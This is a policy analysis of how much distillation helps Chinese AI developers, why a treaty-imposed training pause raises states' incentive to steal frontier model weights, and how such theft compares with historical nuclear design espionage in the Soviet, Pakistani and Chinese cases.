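- Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound.
- OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests.

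One saving is in tokens and the other is in parameters, and neither is easy to convert into FLOP. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, which is roughly what many Chinese companies face. It would also be surprised if a student model matched the broad abilities of a teacher a hundred times its size.

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites Alibaba's report that, in post-training, distilling its large Qwen3 models into small ones took about a tenth of the chip time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. A teacher model provides feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually provides one score for a whole attempt. But Alibaba owned the teacher and could use its probabilities, and the comparison excludes the compute used to train that teacher.

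A several-fold saving in compute would weaken the draft treaty's cap but not make it useless. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 66 times the draft's limit for any training run. If distillation made a run at the limit five times as productive, the run would still need about 13 times as much compute to match GPT-5. Better algorithms since 2025 would close some of that gap. At the threefold yearly rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate, a fivefold saving equals about a year and a half of algorithmic progress.

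### Why narrow tests overstate the gain

An imitator chooses what to ask the teacher, and the student improves most on those tasks. If the imitator asks for thousands of solutions to competition maths problems, the student will score close behind the teacher on a maths benchmark. That benchmark doesn't measure skill at law, chemistry or week-long programming projects, on which the student may not have improved at all.

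An easy test also makes a student model look closer to its teacher than it is, because the best models all score near the top. R1 and its 7-billion-parameter student are less than 5 points apart on MATH but 22 points apart on GPQA.

Combining skills is harder still. Wang and colleagues trained a student on programming and on working with long documents, with a separate teacher for each. The student improved on tests of each skill, but on programming tasks that involved long documents, it did about as well as before the training and worse than either teacher. The losses on harder maths problems disappeared in their experiments when they used both a more capable teacher and broader data. An imitator can do the same, but it then needs many more queries, which makes it more expensive than a narrow campaign.

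Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, with or without distillation. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers can't train on.

### The dispute over Chinese models

The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' AI development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies wanted the data, but not how much the data improved their models.

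*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to put this much effort into distillation if it didn't work. It adds that China has a less developed industry for selling expert-written training data than the United States, so Chinese AI companies may depend on American models for data they can't buy at home. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

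Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the effect of distillation varies a great deal. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would make a negligible difference to its next model. He estimated that Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. But a developer still has to work out how to use the data, and training on text from a good teacher model sometimes makes the student model worse. He did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training abilities.

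After Kimi K3's release, Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation was most useful at the start of post-training, especially when a developer moved into a field where it had little experience. His example was a physics benchmark on which American companies were far ahead. He thought distillation's overall effect was shrinking because reinforcement learning now accounted for more of a model's final performance. He also thought Claude Fable 5 had probably appeared too late to affect K3, which contradicts the American agencies.

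Beren Millidge, who works at the AI developer Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that distilled data mostly gives a model a "cold start", enough initial skill for reinforcement learning to take hold. In his view, the large gains then come from training the model on its own attempts, which a developer has to organise for itself. If Chinese companies lost access to American models, he expects they could pay Chinese experts to write examples, or have their own models generate many answers and keep the good ones. Both would be slower or more expensive, but he doesn't think losing access would hold the companies back much.

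DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports Millidge's view. It came within 2 points of the final R1 on AIME without any distilled examples in its post-training, though its pre-training data may have included text by other AI models. It also excelled in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so it is weaker evidence about fields where a teacher's judgement would be harder to replace.

Lambert and Millidge have both trained models on synthetic data, and both have an interest in keeping the practice acceptable. They and the agencies disagree partly because they are answering different questions. A company may rely heavily on distillation because it is the cheapest way to get started, yet lose only some time and money if it has to stop.

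A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The next day, however, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) reported that Z.AI's GLM 5.1 had beaten Claude Opus 4.6, its alleged teacher, in a test of ten scenarios where a model had to find and exploit a security flaw. The flaws were not public, so Z.AI could not have trained its model on them. Qwen 3.6 Plus, which has the same alleged teacher, also often did better than Opus 4.6.

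Ten scenarios in one field are too few to rank the models in general, and two newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still beat GLM 5.1. The test also does not show how GLM 5.1 acquired its skill. The result is relevant to distillation only if Z.AI distilled Opus 4.6, in which case GLM 5.1 outperformed the model it was distilled from at this work, probably with the help of other training.

### What the lag figures measure

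Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. Open-weight models lagged by four months on average, or six if they have to score higher outright rather than come within the margin of error. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

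A separate comparison by Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The two figures cover different models and periods, so the three-month difference between them doesn't show that China caught up. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute did find a shrinking gap, with leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

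Kimi K3 came out after Epoch AI's four-month estimate. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described K3 as level with models that had been America's best only weeks before. SCSP gives it an index score of 158, against 163 for Claude Fable 5. The head of Arena, a company that ranks models, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones.

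All these figures are less precise than they look. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so the lag depends on whether one compares a model with the next stronger one or the next weaker one, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Unreleased models also make the true gap larger than the public one.

A lag cannot show what distillation contributed, because many combinations of causes produce the same number of months. A simple model makes this clear. Let effective computing power mean computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If it grows at a steady rate at the frontier, then:

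lag in years = log(compute disadvantage ÷ saving) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Suppose the growth is tenfold a year and a Chinese company has a tenth of its American rival's computing power. With no saving, it would be a year behind. A seven-month lag implies a saving of about 2.6-fold. Distillation could account for all of that, but so could better algorithms, or smuggled chips that made the real disadvantage smaller than tenfold. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make a similar division between homegrown capability and capability that comes from the United States, and put distillation in the second group, along with smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research.

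Chinese models' strengths and weaknesses don't show how much they gained from distillation either. The models are closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. CNAS points out that this could mean that science and programming are easier to distil, or that Chinese companies chose to spend their limited resources on useful skills.

A company that can copy frontier models should need fewer experiments, so its spending on experiments might indicate how much distillation helps. Epoch AI found that MiniMax devoted a larger share of its research computing to final training runs, as this theory predicts, but that Z.AI did not. With data from only three companies, Epoch AI called the result inconclusive.

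CNAS describes an experiment that would directly measure how much distillation adds, by training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and comparing the results. Outsiders have neither the data nor the starting model, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies could run smaller versions of the experiment, but none has published one.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

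A student that only imitates is aiming at its teacher's level. To do better, it needs information that the teacher's answers don't contain.

Checking the answers is one source of such information. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of programming problem 60% of the time. If the imitator tests every answer and keeps only those that work, the student learns only from correct answers and may become more reliable than the teacher. The student may also have other strengths from pre-training, or learn from several teachers with different strengths.

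Some student models have outperformed their teachers in experiments. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), a student with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.1% on six benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the same student averaged about 66%. The teacher's size overstates its advantage over the student, since it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

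*Beyond the Teacher* (2026) followed smaller models as they learned to act as agents. A student that began much weaker than its teacher overtook it partway through training, then lost much of its lead as the distillation continued. At first, distillation mainly corrected the student's bad decisions. Later, it also trained the student out of successful choices that the teacher would not have made. The paper proposes to stop correcting a student's action when it was part of a successful attempt.

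Lambert recalls a similar case among commercial models, when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of Sonnet's lead to distillation from Opus inside the company. An outside imitator would not have Anthropic's full access to both models.

An imitator would need a student of comparable size and a great deal of reinforcement learning on its own tasks to surpass a frontier model in general ability. Lambert points out that the student has to generate its own attempts, and the draft treaty would probably count that computation towards its post-training limit. An imitator that stayed within the limit could plausibly surpass its teacher in a few fields where programs can check the answers, but no published experiment shows a student surpassing its teacher in general ability.

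## Why a pause in training changes the value of theft

A stolen model gives a state an advantage only until the state could have had an equally good one without stealing it. That takes months while developers everywhere keep training, but it could take years if a treaty halts large training runs.

The example below uses a five-year pause, as in Plan A, a proposal by the non-profit AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan's aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China would pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

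### A formula for the thief's choice

A state considering a theft can weigh the expected gain against the cost and the risk:

net gain = (p × V × T) − C − (q × F)

- p is the chance that the theft succeeds.
- V is the yearly value of having the stolen model instead of the state's own best model.
- T is the number of years before the state could get an equally good model in another way.
- C is the cost of the operation.
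- q is the chance that the victim discovers who did it, and F is the penalty that follows.

Suppose p is 50%, V is $2 billion, C is $200 million, q is 30% and F is $1 billion. These figures are illustrative, although C lies between RAND's limits for a standard state operation and a top-priority one. In an open race, T is about four to seven months, roughly how far Chinese models trail American ones. In the pause, T is five years, 9 to 15 times as long.

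| | Race, matched in 4 months | Race, matched in 7 months | Five-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the theft | $0.33 billion | $0.58 billion | $5 billion |
| Cost plus expected penalty | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Net gain | −$0.17 billion | $0.08 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Penalty needed to deter the theft | $0.4 billion | $1.3 billion | $16 billion |
| Chance of success at which the theft breaks even | 75% | 43% | 5% |

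The theft roughly breaks even during the race but is very profitable during the pause, because its value grows with time while its cost and penalty stay the same. To deter theft during the pause, the victim would have to threaten a penalty at least 12 times as large, or improve its security until fewer than one attempt in 20 succeeded.

Nobody knows the real values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, so a 50% chance of success is not obviously too high. The yearly value is harder to guess. In a short and admittedly hasty essay, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that stolen weights are worth little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. A thief would also struggle to profit from selling access, because the original company has more chips and lower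 costs. But an unreleased model that made AI research five times as fast would be worth much more to a state that was behind. The models frozen under Plan A might well be that useful.

### Why the value might not last five years

The formula assumes that the state steals the model on the first day and that the pause lasts its full term. Some arms-control agreements have lasted for decades, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A five-year pause with a one-in-five chance of collapsing at the end of each year would last 3.4 years on average, and the expected value of the theft would fall from $5 billion to about $3.4 billion.

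It also assumes that nobody can lawfully train an equally good model during the pause. Better algorithms could make that possible even under a fixed cap. At a threefold improvement each year, the time needed is:

years = log(FLOP used for the stolen model ÷ FLOP allowed by the cap) ÷ log(3)

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, it would take 3.8 years before an equally capable model could be trained under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. At 60-fold a year, the top of the range that Barnett cites, it would take about one year. The draft treaty's ban on research into more efficient training would slow these gains, and so keep a stolen model useful for longer.

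A state could also catch up by training in secret. Gan estimates how long this would take with a simple equation for a country that is behind:

monthly progress = own research + (δ × gap)

The second term stands for knowledge that spreads from the leader, which closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. When the leader stops, this help fades as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lead would suggest. If own research proceeds at a constant speed a, and the gap at the start is G, then:

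catch-up time = log(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

In Gan's main example, which also allows for faster research as computing power grows, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the country waits a year before it starts to cheat, it then needs only 8.6 months, because its stock of chips has grown. If it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months. The example's starting point is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, so the result is an illustration of the effect, not a forecast.

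Stealing a model becomes more valuable to a state as inspectors get better at preventing secret training. A state that could run its normal programme in secret would save at most a year by stealing weights, but good inspections would prevent it from running that programme. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Theft would give such a project a finished frontier model at the start.

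### Distilling a model that stands still

In an open race, by the time an imitator has collected a teacher model's answers, filtered them and trained a student on them, the teacher's owner may have released a better model. During a pause, the imitator can return to the same teacher for years, find where the student is weak and ask the teacher more questions in those areas.

Gan's equation shows the difference. If the leader keeps advancing at a steady speed, the gap settles at:

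(leader's speed − follower's own research speed) ÷ δ

A leader whose research moves faster than the follower's own research therefore always stays some distance ahead. If both stop their research but knowledge keeps spreading, the gap shrinks towards zero. At the 10.6% monthly rate in Gan's example, about 28% of the gap would remain after one year and 8% after two.

Those percentages probably exaggerate what distillation could do. Gan's rate covers every way knowledge spreads, and his scenario of a compliant pause assumes that neither country adopts improvements from the other. A small student model may also stop improving well before it matches its teacher, however many questions the imitator asks the teacher, and the draft treaty limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP. An imitator would probably get closest to the teacher's performance in the few fields where it concentrated its questions.

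Successful distillation would make theft less attractive. A state that could match most of the capabilities of a rival's model in two years by asking it questions would gain less from stealing the weights. Blocking access to the model would make theft more attractive by leaving it as one of the few ways to catch up.

### What makes theft less attractive

During a pause, a state that relied on theft would need to steal only one model to stay near the frontier, because no stronger models would appear. In a five-year race, it would need to steal a new model 9 to 15 times.

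How much that matters depends on whether the thief can keep its access. A thief that stays in a company's network and copies each new model with little extra effort could do about as well in a race as in a pause, or better, because each model is more capable than the last. Banerjee thinks a thief might get only one chance, since the victim would tighten its security afterwards, but would not be surprised if there were many. A thief with only one chance has a reason to wait for a better model during a race, but not during a pause.

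Waiting also makes theft riskier because defenders have time to improve their security. Suppose two years of security work cut the chance of success from 50% to 10%. With three years of the pause left, the expected value of a theft would be 0.1 × $2 billion × 3, or $0.6 billion, barely more than its cost and expected penalty. The best time to steal would therefore be early in the pause or just before it, while the leading companies are still well below SL5. Barnett warns that a thief may have taken the weights before governments begin to watch for theft. A long public negotiation could make the problem worse by revealing which models are about to become scarce.

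The thief also risks losing the treaty. Gan assigns illustrative values to each outcome for a country:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

If discovery would restart the race, a secret advance stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery in time exceeds (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. A theft that only brought the thief level might be worth less, say 2.8. A 17% chance of discovery would then be enough to deter it.

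The threat to end the pause works only if the victim would carry it out, and Gan finds that it might not. In the AI Futures Project scenario he bases his calculations on, an immediate race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. Theft makes the decision harder still, because ending the pause would not get the weights back.

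A threat to punish theft may be more credible if carrying it out would not end the pause. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to specific responses to weight theft, such as economic sanctions, and calls the lack of such a strategy a significant gap. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* likewise argues for penalties for distillation, which it describes as offering a high expected benefit at almost no expected cost. It proposes export restrictions first, then full financial sanctions if the companies do not stop. In the five-year example, however, even a $1 billion penalty that was certain to be imposed would leave the thief with a gain of $3.8 billion.

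### States that are behind, level or outside the treaty

The table applies the formula to three states during a five-year pause. The penalty for a member rises from $1 billion to $6 billion, on the assumption that the treaty is worth $1 billion a year to each member and that discovery of a theft would end it at once. The chance of success, the chance of discovery and the cost are unchanged.

| State | Yearly value of the model | Useful life | Net gain in the pause | Net gain in a race |
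|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member that is behind | $2 billion | 5 years | $3 billion | −$0.2 billion to $0.1 billion |
| Member that is level | $0.2 billion | 5 years | −$1.5 billion | −$0.5 billion to −$0.4 billion |
| Non-member with few chips | $1 billion | 2 years | $0.5 billion | −$0.3 billion to −$0.2 billion |

For the state that is behind, the stolen model's longer useful life outweighs the risk of losing the treaty. That risk would make the theft unprofitable only if the treaty were worth at least $3 billion a year to that state, which is more than the stolen model is worth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a frontrunner, which can pause from a position of strength, and a laggard, which is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

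A laggard may still value the treaty highly. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China would welcome a deal because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. But a simple halt would preserve the gap rather than create a tie. Plan A comes closer to a tie because it lets both countries train up to the same rising ceiling before the pause. The AI Futures Project's *ai 2040 transparency plan* would also make nearly all AI research public, so that companies and countries that are behind can catch up lawfully. If they could do so in a year, the expected value of the theft in the first example would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion. However, secret projects would get the published algorithms too.

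Theft by the trailing country could also end the treaty sooner. In Gan's example, the leader has up to 12 months to respond to secret training because the other country starts from behind. With stolen weights, that country would start even with the leader and could pull ahead as soon as it began to improve the model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges an agreement's stability by how much a state improves its chance of winning the race by breaking the agreement first. By that measure, theft followed by secret training is more dangerous than either alone.

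A state that is level with its rival gains little from theft, because it already has a comparable model. It might still gain something if the stolen model is better in some fields, or if the rival has a stronger model that it has not released. But to get ahead of the rival's best model, the state would have to train, which inspectors watch for. Gan finds agreements between equals fragile even without theft, because a state that trained in secret would pull ahead at once and leave the other less time to respond.

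A non-member has no treaty benefits to lose, so only outside penalties can deter it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The table uses this estimate as the stolen model's useful life. If the members denied the non-member the chips to train its own model, the stolen model could stay useful for all five years, and the net gain would rise to $2 billion. Having fewer chips would also limit how many copies the non-member could run, but that would matter little for narrow weapons work.

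### Whether security should come first

These incentives support the view that governments should secure the most capable models before they agree to a pause. The *ai 2040 transparency plan* makes security against states a basic requirement of Plan A. It says that leaked weights would greatly accelerate secret projects, though a leak would not necessarily be fatal, and that such security will become necessary once AI matches top human experts. An earlier essay, Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs*, argues that algorithmic secrets need this protection years before the weights do, because companies are already developing the methods for future models.

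Nobody has achieved this level of security, so a pause that had to wait for perfect security might never begin. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) calls this level unprecedented and compares it with the secret town built for the Manhattan Project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI could help attackers more than defenders, or the reverse, and that operations short of weight theft could also take away much of a leader's advantage.

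Better weight security could also encourage racing. The forum post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if the loser of a race can steal the winner's model, winning brings only a short lead and losing does less harm. Securing the weights therefore increases both the benefit of winning and the fear of losing. This objection is weaker when security improves as part of a treaty, because a working treaty limits the race.

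Another view is that strong security could make a treaty unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if the United States kept its lead through chip export controls and very strong protection for weights, it could regulate frontier AI at home without fearing that others would build it, at least in the short term. But security does not stop a rival's own research. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months, or about 15 if tighter security halves the rate at which knowledge spreads. These estimates leave time for a short domestic pause but are far below five years.

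Barnett and Scher et al. would rather halt training before anyone has built a dangerous model. In the formula, this keeps V low, so a long useful life matters less. It also avoids the problem of leftover copies, which later security cannot solve. Developers make many copies of a model during training, and Barnett points out that a state has no reliable way to prove to others that it has deleted them all. If a thief already had a copy, governments would have to control the small clusters that could run it. The weakness of this position is that nobody knows in advance which model will be the first dangerous one, so it is hard to know when to halt.

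In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an informal conversation, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs argues that states have unusually strong incentives to cheat on AI because it is useful even in secret, whereas weapons of mass destruction have little everyday use and deter only if others know about them. The contributor expects states to break a ban on training within three or four years, an opinion offered without a supporting calculation. Even a pause that short would keep a stolen model useful for 5 to 12 times as long as it would be in an open race, so a government that expects the pause to fail early would still have good reason to secure its weights before the pause begins.

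## Nuclear design espionage compared with the theft of weights

The value of a stolen secret to a state depends partly on how much work remains after the theft. In nuclear espionage, the best-documented comparison, states that obtained designs still needed years of industrial work to build a weapon, whereas a state with stolen weights may need only weeks to run the model.

### The American plutonium bomb

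A nuclear weapons programme has to produce fissile material, the plutonium or uranium-235 that sustains a chain reaction, and design a weapon around it. Soviet spies in the wartime American, British and Canadian project helped the Soviet programme with both tasks, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, did the most damage. He worked in New York in 1944 on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and then on the bomb at Los Alamos from August 1944 to June 1946. Britain had vouched for him, and the Americans accepted its word without further inquiry. He gave the Soviet Union extensive written data on both projects. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, added sketches of parts for the bomb's explosive system.

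On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb. Soviet scientists had been working on their own design, but Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, told The Independent that they copied the American one because they already knew it worked.

Most estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project fall between six months and three years. The Joint Committee credited Fuchs, Greenglass and two other scientists with saving at least 18 months, although it was unsure whether one of those other two had spied before he fled east in 1950. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, said all the spies together saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). The historian David Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have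 built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies a saving of two to three years.

These are all guesses about what would have happened without espionage, and national and professional pride influenced the debate. *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejected the claim that Soviet intelligence, not Soviet physicists, had produced the bomb. The historian Michael Gordin questions whether espionage saved any time, because the scientists had to check everything the spies sent. But he accepts that it removed much of the uncertainty.

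The Soviet Union had most of this information by the end of 1945, more than three and a half years before the test. One reason for the delay was that it had very little uranium. Chernyshev (2025), of the Russian Federal Nuclear Center, argues that an earlier decision to speed up the project would hardly have produced the bomb sooner, because the raw material was not available. In May 1945 the main Soviet laboratory had seven tonnes of uranium oxide, according to Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*. The first research reactor needed 46 tonnes of uranium, and the first reactor for making plutonium needed 150.

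Soviet search teams found about 300 tonnes of uranium compounds in occupied Germany. According to Oleynikov, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, believed this saved a year. Chernyshev quotes him as saying the German uranium saved "several years". By either account, the captured uranium may have saved as much time as espionage did.

The Soviet Union also had to build an industry. The plutonium reactor needed more than 1,000 tonnes of very pure graphite, and 45,000 people worked on building the site. The reactor started in June 1948, and the plant that extracted the plutonium opened that December, but the metal for the bomb was not ready until August 1949. The skills of German scientists also helped. A CIA assessment found that they had probably brought forward uranium metal production by 6 to 12 months.

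Gaseous diffusion took even longer. Although Fuchs had studied the process in 1944, Soviet engineers did not fully master it until 1950. At the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium, according to Chernyshev, while the United States had produced about 950.

### Centrifuge designs from the Netherlands

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for producing fissile material. From 1972 to 1975 he worked for FDO, a Dutch contractor to Urenco. Urenco is a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium (raises its share of uranium-235) in fast-spinning centrifuges. Khan's clearance did not cover secret papers, but a misunderstanding let him work on them, according to NonPro Archive's *Part 1* (2021).

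In September 1974 Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. Later that year he spent 16 days translating documents on two advanced German centrifuges, unsupervised, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005). He returned to Pakistan with stolen designs in December 1975 and founded an enrichment laboratory the next year, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Pakistan lacked the expertise and technology to build centrifuges from drawings alone, so it sent purchasing agents to its embassies, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. By August 1975 it was buying parts from Urenco's European suppliers.

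*A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) reports the dates Khan later gave for the programme. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978 and reached 90% enrichment, suitable for weapons, by early 1983. In December 1984, nine years after he brought the designs home, Khan told the president that Pakistan could test a bomb at a week's notice. There is no widely accepted estimate of how much longer Pakistan would have needed without the designs.

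Pakistan may have stolen centrifuge designs again after 1975. Arms Control Wonk's *When Did Pakistan Stop Theiving?* discusses a later Pakistani centrifuge that resembled one Urenco developed between 1979 and 1983, after Khan had left. If Pakistan copied that design, it had to steal again to keep up with Urenco.

Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also bought a bomb design, but gave up its programme in 2003 without a working enrichment plant. American intelligence had known about Khan for decades and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest him so that it could keep watching him.

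### The Cox Report and its critics

In May 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American nuclear warheads, including the W88, a compact warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *China* describes the main public evidence, a secret Chinese document with design information on the W88. A man who approached the CIA gave the agency the document in 1995, and the committee said Chinese intelligence had directed him to. Nobody has established why China would reveal such a theft.

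The committee said that stolen technology had helped China leap from 1950s-era weapons to modern ones in "a handful of years", but it did not estimate how many years China had saved. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999), the committee conceded that the effect was hard to assess because so much was unknown. Committee member John Spratt called it "a reach" to say that stolen secrets had put China's design information on a par with America's.

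American intelligence agencies were more cautious, concluding in April 1999 that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons by steering it away from less promising approaches. They did not know whether China had obtained blueprints, and they saw no sign of new weapons in service. A presidential advisory panel endorsed this assessment and rejected both the claim that China had learned very little and the claim that it had nearly duplicated the W88.

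*The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford University critique, objected that the committee gave readers no way to separate stolen information from published sources and China's own research. The committee's former deputy staff director replied that the committee's main findings rested on classified evidence, which outsiders could not check. China said it had developed its weapons itself. The FBI's investigation also left the matter unresolved. Its chief suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, and prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

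China had been building nuclear weapons since the 1960s, so fissile material was not its main obstacle, but it still had to test any new design. Johnston and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that stolen information could produce a new generation of weapons without nuclear tests, and American weapon designers thought the same of stolen computer models. China tested smaller warheads between 1992 and 1996, then stopped testing and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

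Computing power may have been another obstacle. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist, said Chinese colleagues had told him they began work on small warheads in the 1970s but lacked the supercomputers to succeed before 1992. China also had few missiles. In 1999 President Clinton said it had fewer than two dozen long-range nuclear weapons, compared with more than 6,000 for the United States.

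### Instructions and working products

The table compares how long each state needed to get a result from what it stole. The Chinese row assumes that the disputed allegations are true.

| What the state obtained | Date | Result | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bomb design (Soviet Union) | By the end of 1945 | Nuclear test, August 1949 | 3.7 years |
| Urenco centrifuge designs (Pakistan) | December 1975 | First enrichment, April 1978 | 2.3 years |
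| | | Bomb ready to test, December 1984 | 9 years |
| American warhead information (China) | By 1988 | Tests of smaller warheads, 1992 to 1996 | At least 4 years |
| A frontier model's weights | Day of the theft | Working copy | Days to weeks, if the state has the chips |

States that obtained nuclear designs still had to make everything the designs described, whereas a thief who takes a model's weights has the finished product and only has to run it.

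A thief also knows that the weights work, because the owner's tests of the model apply equally to the stolen copy. Soviet leaders chose the American design because it had already worked, but their engineers could still have made the plutonium badly or assembled the bomb wrongly.

The papers that Fuchs passed on are more like stolen algorithmic insights than stolen weights, because such insights also take industrial resources and skilled people to use. The nuclear precedent is therefore more reassuring about the theft of insights than about the theft of weights.

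Stolen weights can save a state less time than a stolen bomb design. In an open race, China might gain four to seven months from stealing weights, which is less than most estimates of the time that spies saved the Soviet bomb program. During a five-year training pause, however, stolen weights could save more time than the spies did.

### Fissile material and chips

The chips needed to run a stolen model are the nearest counterpart to fissile material. Both are hard to make, and inspectors can count both. But the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors after it got the bomb design, while a state that steals a model may already have plenty of chips, as China does.

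Chips are also reusable. Every bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so a limit on fissile material limits the number of bombs. A chip can run a stolen model for years, or switch to a newer one as soon as the thief obtains it. Chips are also harder to control because companies throughout the economy use them, while few organisations have a legitimate need for separated plutonium.

Copying a model's weights produces a second working model, while a copied bomb design still has to be built. The number of copies of the model that can run at once still depends on the available chips. Reselling stolen weights is therefore more dangerous than reselling bomb designs. Libya bought designs and parts but never got a working plant from them, whereas a buyer of stolen weights with a few suitable servers could be using the model within weeks.

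Weights age while developers elsewhere keep training, whereas a bomb built to the 1945 design could still destroy a city today.

How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A model that can help design a weapon will still be able to do so in ten years, but one that finds software flaws may become less useful sooner, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the same flaws.

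### What arms control did about stolen designs

Governments first tried to keep the designs secret. In the 1960s the United States pressed the Netherlands and other countries to classify centrifuge technology. The treaty that established Urenco also required, according to NonPro Archive, that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agree before a foreigner could see such information, but Khan saw it despite these restrictions.

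Nobody could take the knowledge back after that. Libya handed over its bomb design when it gave up its programme, but Khan's network may still have kept other copies.

Arms control therefore concentrated on material and facilities. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the amounts, seal containers and install cameras. Supplier countries restrict exports of equipment such as centrifuge parts. A state with a bomb design can't build a bomb without breaking these controls, unless it has fissile material outside them.

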